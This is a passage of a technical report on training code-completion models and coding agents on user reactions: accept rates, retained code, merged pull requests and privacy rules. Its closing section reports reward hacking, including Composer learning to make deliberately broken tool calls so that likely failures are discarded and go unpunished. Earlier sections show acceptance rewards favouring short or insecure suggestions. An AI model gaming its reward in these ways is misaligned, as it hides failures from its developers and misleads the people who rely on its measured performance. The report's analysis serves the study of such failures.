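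A direct comparison would train two copies of one model on the same number of user reactions. One copy would update every few hours, collecting reactions as it went, while the other would learn from a single log collected at the start. Researchers would then test both on new users and on a broad set of older abilities. Cursor has published no such experiment for Tab or Composer, so the claim that live updates beat training on a log rests mostly on policy gradient theory and Cursor's before-and-after figures.

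### Whose reactions can the companies use?

Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* that it won't train on customer data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on. When the setting is off, Cursor may use prompts, code and editor actions to train its models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same wording on 9 September 2026, a few weeks after SpaceX's purchase took effect. The reactions in Cursor's loops should therefore come only from people who have Privacy Mode off. Cursor's accounts of the loops don't give the share of users who have it off.

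GitHub changed its rules in 2026. Its product chief, Mario Rodriguez, explained in GitHub's announcement that its first models learned from public code and handmade samples. In the year before the announcement, the company began to add records of Microsoft employees using Copilot, and it says that this raised accept rates in several programming languages. From 24 April 2026, it extended the practice to ordinary users on individual plans, unless they opt out. The data can include

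- suggestions that the user accepted or modified
- prompts and the code around the cursor
- comments, file names and movements through the project
- thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Several groups are exempt. According to GitHub's documentation, its contracts prohibit training on data from Business and Enterprise plans without the customer's authorization. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reports that student and teacher accounts are also exempt. GitHub also says it doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is just stored on its servers. But if an individual subscriber uses Copilot in a private repository, the code that Copilot reads can become training data.

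Workplace rules can narrow the sample further. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires staff to use the university's own Business or Enterprise licences for its code, unless they have written approval in advance to use a personal plan with training disabled. Code from an institution with such a rule shouldn't reach GitHub's training data.

The resulting sample has a larger share of hobbyists and freelancers, and a smaller share of people in large organisations, than the whole user base. This can change what a model learns. In a made-up case, individual users are 30% of the user base and accept one kind of suggestion 40% of the time, while company users are the other 70% and accept it 15% of the time. Overall, users accept 22.5% of these suggestions, so under the 25% threshold from Jain's simplified reward, the model should not make them. But if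 training uses only the individual users' reactions, the model will learn to make them to everyone.

Both approaches have this bias, and collecting more data from the same people doesn't reduce it. A company that retrains periodically has more time to correct it, for example by giving more weight to individual users whose projects resemble company code. It can also recruit volunteers, as GitHub did for its next-edit model. JetBrains collected the code around the cursor only from its own employees, for one programming language. It decided not to test models trained on that code with customers because it considered them too likely to leak sensitive information.

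Online training also makes it harder to remove the influence of a user's data from the model if she changes her mind about sharing it. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says that opting out stops collection "from that point forward", and that users can separately ask for their personal data to be deleted. With a fixed dataset, a company can delete someone's records before training the next model from scratch. In an online loop, each checkpoint builds on the one before, and users react to models already shaped by earlier users' reactions. To remove one developer's influence completely, the company would have to return to the checkpoint before her first reaction and discard all the training since then, including training on other users' reactions.

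## Does acceptance show that a suggestion was good?

A developer who accepts a suggestion has usually read it, and she knows better than any test or grader what she is trying to write. This is a good reason to treat acceptance as a sign of quality, and a study of Copilot's early users gives it some support.

### The 2022 Copilot study

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, looked for a measure in Copilot's logs that matched how productive developers felt. The researchers, all GitHub employees, emailed a survey to 17,420 users of the free preview and linked 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage data. The survey had 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged each person's agreement with them into a single score.

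The developers accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. Of all the usage measures, the accept rate correlated most strongly with the productivity score, at 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Measures of whether accepted code stayed in the file correlated slightly less strongly. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough draft the developer reworks can help more than a correct line that saves a few keystrokes.

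The 27% is now mainly of historical interest, because it describes a single model from early 2022. The correlation of 0.24 was also modest, since it means the accept rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the scores.

A bigger problem for training is that the study compared developers who all used the same model. People who write a lot of routine code may accept more suggestions and also feel more productive. If so, training the model to raise its accept rate wouldn't necessarily make any of them more productive. Ziegler and colleagues make a similar point with a developer who accidentally accepts 80% of suggestions because of a faulty Tab key. They recommend using the accept rate to compare small changes to a model, but not as the only measure of quality.

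### Do developers work faster with the model they accept more?

*AIDev* (2026) concludes from earlier research that developers in controlled studies often feel more productive even when completion times and success rates don't consistently improve.

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, compared accept rates with working speed. They gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Participants had either code completions, a chat window or no assistant. The table compares the three models that were tested for completions. The times for each model combine people who used it for completions with people who used its chat version. People with no assistant took an average of 400 seconds per task.

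| Model | Accept rate | Helpfulness rating out of 10 | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | 78 seconds faster |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | 10 seconds slower |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | 64 seconds faster |

Ranking the models by accept rate gives the same order as ranking them by helpfulness ratings, which fits the Copilot study. GPT-3.5 had the highest accept rate, and its users were also the fastest. But the smaller CodeLlama model had a higher accept rate than the larger one, although people using the larger one finished their tasks sooner. Participants often complained that the larger model's completions ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language, which may explain why they accepted so few.

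The evidence for this reversal is weak. Neither the difference in accept rate between the two CodeLlama models nor the larger model's time saving was statistically significant. No two groups differed significantly in the number of tasks they solved correctly. The models are old, and 35 minutes on unfamiliar exercises is quite unlike a week on one's own project. Still, a company that chose between the two CodeLlama models by accept rate would probably have picked the one that helped less.

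### Why acceptance favours short suggestions

A longer suggestion gives the developer more to object to. If each line of a seven-line suggestion independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole suggestion is right only 48% of the time. A model can therefore get more acceptances by offering only the first line.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict acceptance has this preference in *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023). They used about 169,000 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. For 164 Python problems with known solutions, they then created candidate suggestions by cutting each solution off after its first token, its second token and so on. Every candidate was correct up to the cut, so the ideal choice was the complete solution.

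When the prompt included the problem description and the first one to three lines of the solution, the candidate with the highest predicted acceptance was often very short. In more than 60 of the 164 problems it fell within the first fifth of the solution, and in at least 40 it was a single token. When the prompt contained only the problem description, the best-scoring candidates were spread about evenly across all lengths.

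This is evidence of a bias towards short suggestions, but no developer saw the candidates, and the experiment didn't train a completion model on acceptance. The prediction model had also learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may have been mostly short. The researchers name this as a limitation.

Ziegler and colleagues describe how cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other can raise the accept rate without helping developers. Suppose developers accept 27 of 100 suggestions. After the change, they accept 54 halves to get the same code, while the other 73 suggestions still produce one rejection each. The accept rate rises from 27% to 42.5%, and the total reward under Jain's simplified scheme rises from 2 to about 22.

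GitHub says it originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible accept rate, but later realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It then added other measures to optimize for, including the number of characters that users accept and keep.

Acceptance also shows only that a developer preferred a suggestion to having none, so she may have accepted a mediocre one because she hadn't seen anything better. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* cites an experiment by Oertel and colleagues in which developers who were encouraged to look beyond the first candidate adopted better completions without becoming less productive.

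### Counting characters and time

Counting accepted characters gives long suggestions more credit than short ones, which reduces the bias towards short suggestions. It can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A shows 100 suggestions of 10 characters each, and model B shows 100 of 40 characters each. The last three rows assume that a developer writes two characters a second, including thinking time, and takes one second to read each of A's suggestions and three seconds to read each of B's.

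| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | 40 | 25 |
| Accept rate | 40% | 25% |
| Accepted characters | 400 | 1,000 |
| Writing time saved | 200 seconds | 500 seconds |
| Reading time | 100 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Net time saved | 100 seconds | 200 seconds |

Model A has the higher accept rate, but model B provides two and a half times as much accepted code. B saves more time under these assumptions, but only if its code needs little repair. If five of B's 25 accepted suggestions each contain a mistake that takes 30 seconds to find and fix, B's net saving falls to 50 seconds and A saves more. Neither the accept rate nor the character count includes reading or repair time.

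Several companies have adopted measures based on the amount of code. Cognition's *The Golden Metrics*, an earlier post from the makers of the code editor Windsurf, argues for "characters per opportunity", which combines the accept rate with factors such as how often a suggestion reaches the developer and how long the accepted ones are. JetBrains uses the share of all code that comes from completions. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the company's A/B tests, this share was 1.3 times higher for Python users who had whole-line suggestions than for those who had only the standard kind. A model can't improve on either measure just by withholding its less certain suggestions.

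A reward for length can make completions too long. An early reinforcement learning version of GitHub's completion model produced overly long completions with too many comments, so GitHub penalized unnecessary comments.

A more direct approach is to estimate the time a suggestion saves. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues derive a rule for this. Showing a suggestion costs the developer the time V to read it and the time L she spends waiting for it. If she accepts, she avoids the time W to write the code herself but spends the time E editing the suggestion. Showing it therefore saves time on average only if her chance of accepting it is above

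P* = (V + L) / (W − E)

The next table applies the formula to three invented cases.

| Suggestion | Reading and waiting (V + L) | Writing by hand (W) | Editing after acceptance (E) | Chance of acceptance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket | 0.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0 seconds | Over 100% |
| One line | 2 seconds | 12 seconds | 2 seconds | 20% |
| Ten-line function | 15 seconds | 120 seconds | 90 seconds | 50% |

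In this example, the bracket wastes time even if developers always accept it, because typing it takes less time than reading the suggestion. The function needs a 50% chance of acceptance because it requires so much editing. A fixed threshold, such as the 25% in Jain's simplified scheme, would be wrong in all three cases.

These times are hard to measure. The researchers tried to predict how long programmers would take to read a suggestion, and their best model explained only 13% of the variation. They expected editing and writing times to be even harder to estimate, so they went back to predicting acceptance. Companies face the same problem, since their logs record acceptance but not how long the developer would have taken without the suggestion.

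### Windsurf's Tab v2

Windsurf's completion feature is called Tab, like Cursor's, and Cognition took it over from the original Windsurf team. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, which the listing site Plushcap dates to 3 February 2026, describes how the company improved the feature. All the results are the company's own.

Cognition argues that an accept rate can be too high. If a model makes suggestions only when its confidence is very high, developers will accept nearly all of them, but it might make only one an hour and suggest only what they were obviously about to type. Cognition therefore decided to keep the frequency of predictions constant and increase the amount of code that the model helps developers write or delete, which depends on both the accept rate and the length of each suggestion.

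Before training the new model, the team fixed its prompt. The old instructions had been copied from Cascade, Windsurf's agent, and included examples and tool descriptions that a completion model doesn't need. Removing them made the instructions 76% shorter. The team also added code from related files and changed how the prompt marked the cursor's position.

The reinforcement learning went wrong at first. In one kind of failure, a developer has just typed `def`, the word that begins a function in Python. The file can't run because the function is unfinished, so the model suggests an edit that would make it run again, such as deleting `def`, even though the developer is about to write the function. Most training for coding models assumes that code should run, which makes sense for finished programs, but a completion model mostly works on code that is still being written. Cognition says that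 this failure was easy to correct, but that there were a thousand more like it. The team repeatedly revised the reward and wrote new evaluations based on what experienced developers considered a good suggestion.

The resulting model produced 54% more characters per prediction on average, with no change in the accept rate. If the number of predictions also stayed the same, and accepted suggestions grew as much as rejected ones, developers got about 54% more code from the feature. They may have got less if they accepted mostly the shorter suggestions. Cognition also says that A/B tests confirmed the improvement, but it gives no sample sizes and doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the better prompts and how much from the training. It doesn't mention updating the model on live reactions every few hours, so its account is evidence about what to optimize rather than about online training.

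Cursor made almost the opposite choice for its own Tab. Training reduced interruptions but seems to have left the number of accepted suggestions roughly the same. By Cognition's standard, this would be little or no progress unless the accepted suggestions also got longer. *The RealHumanEval* gives Cursor's choice some support, because its participants' three most common requests for improving completions included less frequent suggestions.

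Cognition's users also disagreed. In interviews, some called a model too aggressive, while others said it wasn't bold enough. The company therefore added a setting that lets each user choose the level of "aggression". The headline claim of 25% to 75% more accepted code probably refers to the range across these levels.

This setting lets users decide how many bad suggestions to tolerate for each good one, a choice that Cursor's designers made for everyone. It also makes the accept rate harder to interpret, because a developer who chooses the boldest level may reject more suggestions than a colleague on a lower level and still be happier with the product.

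### Accepted code with security flaws

Developers can reject code that looks wrong, but many security flaws aren't visible in a quick reading. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, studied such flaws in next-edit suggestions. In one scenario, a developer replaces the library her program uses to read XML files. The old code included settings that stop a malicious file from making the program load outside data. In 3,000 trials, an open-source model called Zeta left the new code vulnerable 46% of the time, typically because it rewrote the library calls correctly but omitted these settings. The new code would still read ordinary files correctly, so the developer would have little reason to reject it.

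The researchers also tried 12 kinds of scenario in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Trae and Zed, and got an insecure result in 78% of 480 cases. They designed the scenarios to reveal weaknesses, so this rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary suggestions are insecure. But it shows that widely used products can make insecure ones.

Their survey suggests that many developers wouldn't notice an insecure suggestion. Of 269 respondents, 81.1% said they had seen insecure next-edit suggestions, but only 12.3% said they explicitly check suggestions for security, and 32.0% said they only skim them or rarely examine them. These are self-reports, mainly from employees of one large technology company and students at one university, and they don't show how much insecure code the respondents accepted.

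If developers don't notice a flaw, a reward based on acceptance can't penalize it. Suppose they accept the safe version of the XML code 40% of the time and the unsafe version 45% of the time, because it is shorter. With a 25% threshold, the expected rewards are 0.15 and 0.20, so training favours the unsafe version. If a security review finds the problem a month later, the model will already have been trained on the acceptances.

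Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether training on acceptance makes suggestions less secure. GitHub doesn't describe updating Copilot's model on live reactions, and Copilot's failure rate was 81%, compared with 78% for Cursor. The comparison gives no sign that Cursor's method made the problem worse or that feedback from millions of developers fixed it.

### What a rejection means

A developer might reject a suggestion because the code is wrong, because it appears at a bad moment, or because she has read it and prefers to type it herself.

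Whether a developer accepts a suggestion seems to depend heavily on its timing. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, distinguish between a model that can't produce a good suggestion and a user who doesn't want one. They trained a filter to decide when to make suggestions, and counted a suggestion as well timed if the developer had explicitly requested it, even if she then rejected it. In *The RealHumanEval*, participants were 3 to 10 times more likely to accept a suggestion they had requested than one that appeared automatically.

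What the developer is doing at the time also affects her reaction. In a study by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they were doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking about new code or checking documentation. A model predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time without these labels and 84% of the time with them. A company's logs don't contain such labels, so its training software can't determine whether the developer disliked a suggestion or was busy with something else.

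Acceptance rates also vary with the time of the week. American developers in the 2022 Copilot data accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The hour itself mattered less than whether developers were working at their usual times. They accepted fewer suggestions when they weren't.

More recent evidence comes from 66,329 reactions at a large technology company. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* reports that a developer's past accept rate and editor version were among the most useful predictors of whether she would accept a suggestion. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older editor versions, although newer versions generally came with newer completion models. Perhaps developers liked the newer models' suggestions less, or perhaps people who updated their editors were harder to please. The accept rate alone isn't enough to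 distinguish between these explanations.

A developer may also learn from a suggestion that she rejects. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi give the example of a suggestion that reminds her of a function whose name she had forgotten, but calls it with the wrong arguments. She rejects the suggestion and writes the correct call herself, probably faster than she would have without it.

Training on acceptance could teach a model to hide helpful suggestions. Suppose 100 developers see a suggestion: 20 accept it, 20 read it and type the same code themselves, and 60 find it wrong. The suggestion was right for 40 of them, but its accept rate is 20%. If the threshold for showing a suggestion is a 25% accept rate, the model would learn to stop showing this one.

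The editor could compare what a developer types next with the suggestion she just rejected, and count a close match as a success. This would catch the 20 people who typed the same code, but probably not someone who borrowed only a function's name. A match also doesn't show that the suggestion helped, because the developer might have written that code anyway.

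## Are retained edits and merged pull requests better rewards?

A developer accepts a suggestion before she has run it, and sometimes before she has read all of it. If a company checks the code later, it also learns how much of the suggestion she kept.

### Strong acceptance

An early measure of this kind comes from Ansible Lightspeed, an assistant from Red Hat and IBM for Ansible, a language that IT staff use to set up and manage computers automatically. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, defined a "strong acceptance" rate, which counts a suggestion only if the user

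- accepts it
- doesn't delete it afterwards
- changes less than half of it
- leaves its critical parts alone.

In Ansible, the critical part is the name of the module that carries out the task, because the lines below depend on it. The table shows what happened to 62,099 suggestions the assistant made to 3,910 people who used it on more than one day.

| Outcome | Suggestions | Share of all suggestions |
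|---|---|---|
| Accepted and left unedited | 24,811 | 40.0% |
| Accepted, less than half changed | 5,672 | 9.1% |
| Accepted, small edit that changed the module name | 306 | 0.5% |
| Accepted, half or more changed | 2,713 | 4.4% |
| Accepted, then deleted | 7,436 | 12.0% |
| Not accepted | 21,161 | 34.1% |

The ordinary accept rate was 65.92%. Strong acceptance, which includes only the first two rows, was 49.08%, so about a quarter of the accepted suggestions failed the stricter test. Users deleted most of those, but a reward for acceptance would still count them as successes. Sahoo and colleagues think some people found the grey preview text hard to read and accepted suggestions to look at them properly.

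Strong acceptance, the stricter measure, also misclassifies some suggestions. Users changed the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions, and in 346 of them they only replaced the full name with its shorter form. Strong acceptance counts these 346 as rejected, even though the model had chosen the right module.

### What counts as the same code?

Sahoo and colleagues compared each suggestion with later contents of the file, and they describe no fixed interval for the comparison. Once a developer commits the code, researchers can follow it for much longer through the project's history, but they have to decide when a line still counts as the same line. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) lists nine choices that researchers have to make in such a study.

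Suppose an agent adds a ten-line function. Over the next month, a developer moves the function to another file, renames a variable that appears on two of its lines, and restructures a third line to fix a bug. The table applies five possible rules to this function.

| What has to stay the same | Share that survives |
|---|---|
| The text at the original line numbers | 0% |
| The text of each line, wherever it moves | 70% |
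| The structure of each line, ignoring names, values and formatting | 90% |
| Every line of the block | 0% |
| More than half the lines of the block | 100% |

Each rule is defensible, and a company could report any of them as "persistence". How long the code is followed also matters. Rahman and colleagues compare five earlier studies, which followed code for between three days and about a year.

### How long does agents' code survive?

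*Will It Survive?*, an earlier paper by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), uses the AIDev dataset. AIDev contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by August 2025, plus some opened by people. The researchers tracked each of 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. Even a one-character edit counted as a change. They left out third-party and automatically generated files, which projects often replace entirely.

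The next table gives the share of code that had changed. A developer sets each task for the "supervised agents" (Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor) and checks the result. Devin's maker markets the agent as a more autonomous software engineer.

| | People | Supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed within 14 days | 9.6% | 8.3% | 12.0% |
| Lines changed by the end of 2025 | 34.5% | 24.1% | 38.0% |
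| Blocks with any line changed by then | 44.8% | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Files with any change by then | 88.2% | 81.3% | 91.5% |

A company that checked after two weeks would miss most of the changes that came later. The end-of-year figures are also biased toward the supervised agents, because their pull requests merged about ten weeks later than the others and so had less time to change. After adjusting for this and comparing code only within the same project, the researchers found that lines from supervised agents changed at a rate 24% lower than people's lines, while Devin's rate was about the same as people's.

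These results weight every pull request equally. When every line was weighted equally instead, neither difference was significant, because a few enormous pull requests dominated. The researchers give the example of a project with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. In that project 91% of the lines have changed, but they all come from 1% of the pull requests. A company that rewards survival also has to choose how to weight its data, since a reward per line would let one huge session outweigh a thousand small ones.

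Other researchers have reported conflicting results. Of the studies that Rahman and colleagues review, one found that people's lines lasted longer than those of every agent it covered, while another found similar rates but more bug fixes to agents' code. Rahman and colleagues later analyzed the first study's lines in 88 ways. Supervised agents' code lasted longer in most of these analyses, and the choice of method mainly affected how much longer. For Devin, comparisons across projects found earlier changes in 15 of the 22 analyses that treated every line as independent, but in only 3 of the 22 that allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Since results for the same lines can vary this much, a persistence figure with no published definition, such as Cursor's for Composer 1.5, is hard to interpret.

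### Why surviving code may not be good code

Code that nobody reads tends to stay unchanged because nobody finds its faults, and such code may be getting more common. In *The Pulse*, an issue of the newsletter Pragmatic Engineer, Gergely discusses a report that Cursor published on its users' habits in spring 2026. The share of changes that agents committed without a manual check rose from about 10% to around 40%. The data is Cursor's own, and the newsletter sometimes describes the figure as a share of developers instead. Either way, a lot of code now enters a project's history without anyone deciding to keep it.

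*Will It Survive?* looks for hidden faults by examining why people later changed the code. If agents' code survived only because its bugs took longer to surface, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the eventual changes to it than of the changes to people's code. They made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' lines and 32.5% of those that changed people's lines, a small difference. But the researchers followed the code for less than a year, and a security flaw can stay unnoticed for longer.

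By the same figures, code often disappears for reasons other than bugs. About 38% of the commits that changed agents' lines added features or other improvements, and 12% dealt with things like updated libraries. For example, a shop that starts selling abroad has to replace a function that assumes a single currency, even if the function has no bugs. These shares are rough because the researchers sorted commits by keywords in the commit messages. In their later paper, keyword rules scored only 0.38 for agreement with human labels and language models scored about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

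Survival also depends heavily on where the code is. In *Will It Survive?*, a simple model given only a file's size and its number of recent changes had a 78% chance of ranking a file that later changed above one that didn't. The chance was 70% for a model given the code itself. The project's age and pace of development matter too, since all the code in an abandoned project survives.

Abandoned projects may do less harm when training an agent than when training a completion model. If nobody will ever touch a project again, an agent's good and bad code both earn a reward of 1, so neither gets an advantage. The updates from such sessions cancel out on average, although they add noise and take up space in the batch. A completion model, however, can earn 0 by making no suggestion. Every accepted suggestion survives in an abandoned project, so the model would learn to interrupt people more often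 in throwaway prototypes, where suggestions are worth least.

An A/B test avoids some of these problems. Random assignment gives both versions a similar mix of busy and abandoned projects, so a difference in survival too large to be chance must come from the models. Survival is therefore safer as a check on a finished model than as the reward for training it, although it still can't reveal faults that nobody has noticed.

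### What a merge decision takes into account

A pull request shows a project's maintainers the proposed changes, a description and usually the results of automated tests. They can comment, ask for changes, edit it themselves, merge it or close it. Before merging, a careful maintainer considers whether the change works, follows the project's conventions, might break something else, and is needed. A developer deciding whether to press Tab to accept a suggested edit can't consider most of this.

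METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much this judgment adds to automatic tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without being told who or what had written them. The main results cover only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

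The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Training that rewarded only passing the tests would have given all of them full reward.

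This is good evidence that merge decisions contain information that tests lack, but the 68% shows how noisy those decisions are. They may be less noisy in practice, since the maintainers were judging old problems without their usual automatic checks. The AI models had only one attempt, whereas a developer can normally respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different for current models.

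Pull requests can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which researchers read agents' rejected pull requests and found that most were rejected because reviewers abandoned them, they were duplicates, or builds or tests failed. Only failing builds or tests clearly point to a problem with the code. If two agents fix the same bug and a maintainer merges the first fix she sees, the other agent gets no reward for work that may be just as good.

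### How often do agents' pull requests merge?

Agents' pull requests merge less often than people's, but the rate depends on the sample.

- *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counts 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in AIDev, from projects that at least 500 GitHub users had starred. Maintainers merged 6,774 of them, or 61%.
- *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers only bug fixes and leaves out Codex. Maintainers rejected 1,497 of 3,225, or 46%.
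- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) divides development into four quarters. Agents' merge rate peaked at 68.2%, while people's stayed between 84.0% and 85.6%.

These rates don't rank agents fairly or measure their ability directly. Codex users, for example, normally review the work before opening a pull request, so Codex's worst attempts may never appear in the data. People may also give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a closer comparison, in which pull requests created with Claude Code were merged less often than other pull requests by the same authors in the same projects.

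### What happens when reviewers can't keep up?

A merge is only as informative as the review before it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

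The number of pull requests each active developer wrote rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The researchers call the merge rate essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%, according to a footnote. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes also stayed flat. But the company had changed how it reviewed pull requests, so these figures may not show that it got twice as many changes of about the same quality.

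| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |

The researchers conclude that "the gate itself has changed". By the end of the study period, about a third of pull requests had no human reviewer, and about four-fifths had no written comment from a human reviewer. A company that used these merges as rewards would partly be training its model on evaluations by other AI systems, which it could do more quickly in simulation.

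This doesn't show that the code got worse. If careless review had let in many more bugs, reversals would probably have risen. The researchers also found no sudden drop in quality. But reversals miss bugs that nobody has found and code that is hard to maintain. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in other data. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. On pull requests with no sign of AI use, the figure was 46%. If a model had been trained on merges over this period, its reward could have risen just because people were reading less closely.

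### Three uses of a merge

Merged pull requests are safest to use in training as worked solutions. In SWE-RL, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2025, a model receives a problem from a past pull request and the relevant code, then writes a fix. The reward is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's patch and the merged one, or −1 if the answer is in the wrong format. SWE-RL computes the similarity with a standard Python text-comparison tool, which Sahoo and colleagues also used to measure edits. If two 200-character patches have 150 matching characters, the score is 2 × 150/400, or 0.75.

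Rewarding a model for matching merged patches can use years of past merges without waiting for a reviewer, because the maintainer's decision only selects the example to imitate. But no maintainer judges the model's own patch. A correct fix in a different function might score close to 0, while a copy of the merged patch with one fatal typo would score almost 1.

A company can also use merges as a product metric. Cursor reports that in June 2026 about a third of one-message conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four-fifths of conversations with 12 or more user messages. The share of those pull requests that merged fell from 67% to 59% as conversations got longer. Multiplying the two rates gives about 22 merges per 100 one-message conversations and at least 47 per 100 long ones, so the long conversations produced merged code more than twice as often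 despite their lower merge rate. Users may have cared more about the tasks they discussed at length, so this doesn't show that talking longer helps.

Third, a company could use merge decisions as a live reward, updating the model each time maintainers merge or reject its current work. Cursor, GitHub, Cognition, JetBrains and Augment Code don't describe doing this in their accounts of how they train their models, and this report documents no deployed system that does. One could still exist, since Cursor keeps Composer's reward formula private and evidently has data on which of its cloud agents' pull requests are merged.

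### What would a merge teach an agent?

A live merge reward would have to divide credit between the agent and the people who repaired its work. Rahman and colleagues examined 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents in AIDev. In 22% of them, both the agent and a person had made substantive changes, and in another 6%, a person had made all the substantive changes.

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to fix the slow export. It reads files, searches or runs tests in 150 of them and writes two lines of code in each of the other 50. The reviewer rewrites 30 of the 100 lines and merges the result three days later. Suppose reviewers merge 60% of similar pull requests, and on average 50% of an agent's lines survive review, counting a rejected pull request as 0%. The table shows each step's reward after subtracting the average.

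| Steps | 1 for a merge | Share of lines that survive | Each line scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 that read, search or test | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 35 that wrote the surviving lines | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 15 that wrote the rewritten lines | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 |

A reward of 1 for the merge makes all 200 steps more likely, including the 15 that produced the code the reviewer replaced. A pull request that merged without edits would get the same +0.4, so this reward doesn't train the agent to write code that needs fewer edits.

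Rewarding the share of surviving lines favors pull requests that need fewer edits. The reward here is 0.7, which is 0.2 above average, while an untouched pull request would score 0.5 above average. If the reviewer had rewritten 60 lines, the reward would be 0.1 below average, and training would make the attempt less likely even though it merged. But training still applies the same number to every step, so here it makes the bad lines more likely along with the good ones.

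Scoring each line separately corrects that, because the steps that wrote the rewritten lines get a negative reward. Steps that wrote no code have no lines to score, so the table gives them the result for the whole attempt. If the agent misread a file at step 12 and this caused all 30 bad lines, training would still make the misreading more likely. The rewards also depend on the survival rule. If the reviewer's only change to 10 of the 30 lines was renaming a variable, a rule that ignores names would count 80% of the lines as surviving instead of 70%, and those 10 lines would get +0.5 instead of −0.5.

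If the model is updated every five hours, the attempt would also be about 14 checkpoints old when it merged. Waiting another month to see whether its lines stay in the code would add more than 140 checkpoints.

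## How can the reward be gamed, by the model or by users?

Whichever user reaction a company chooses as its reward, the model may learn to raise the measured reward in a way the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to improve its score on a complexity metric. They think the risk is greater in live training than in simulation, because the model can exploit a flaw anywhere in the system that collects reactions and turns them into rewards. They describe two cases from Composer's training.

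### Broken tool calls

Some of Composer's tool calls are invalid, and Cursor originally discarded the examples that contained them. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then never received a negative reward.

The numbers in this and the next case are illustrative, since Cursor has not published its formula. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. If the model has a 20% chance of success on a task, a real attempt gets an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. In the policy gradient, each example changes the weights in proportion to its reward, so discarding an example with a broken call has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. Because 0 is higher than −0.6, training favours the broken call.

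| Chance of success | Real attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 60% | +0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |

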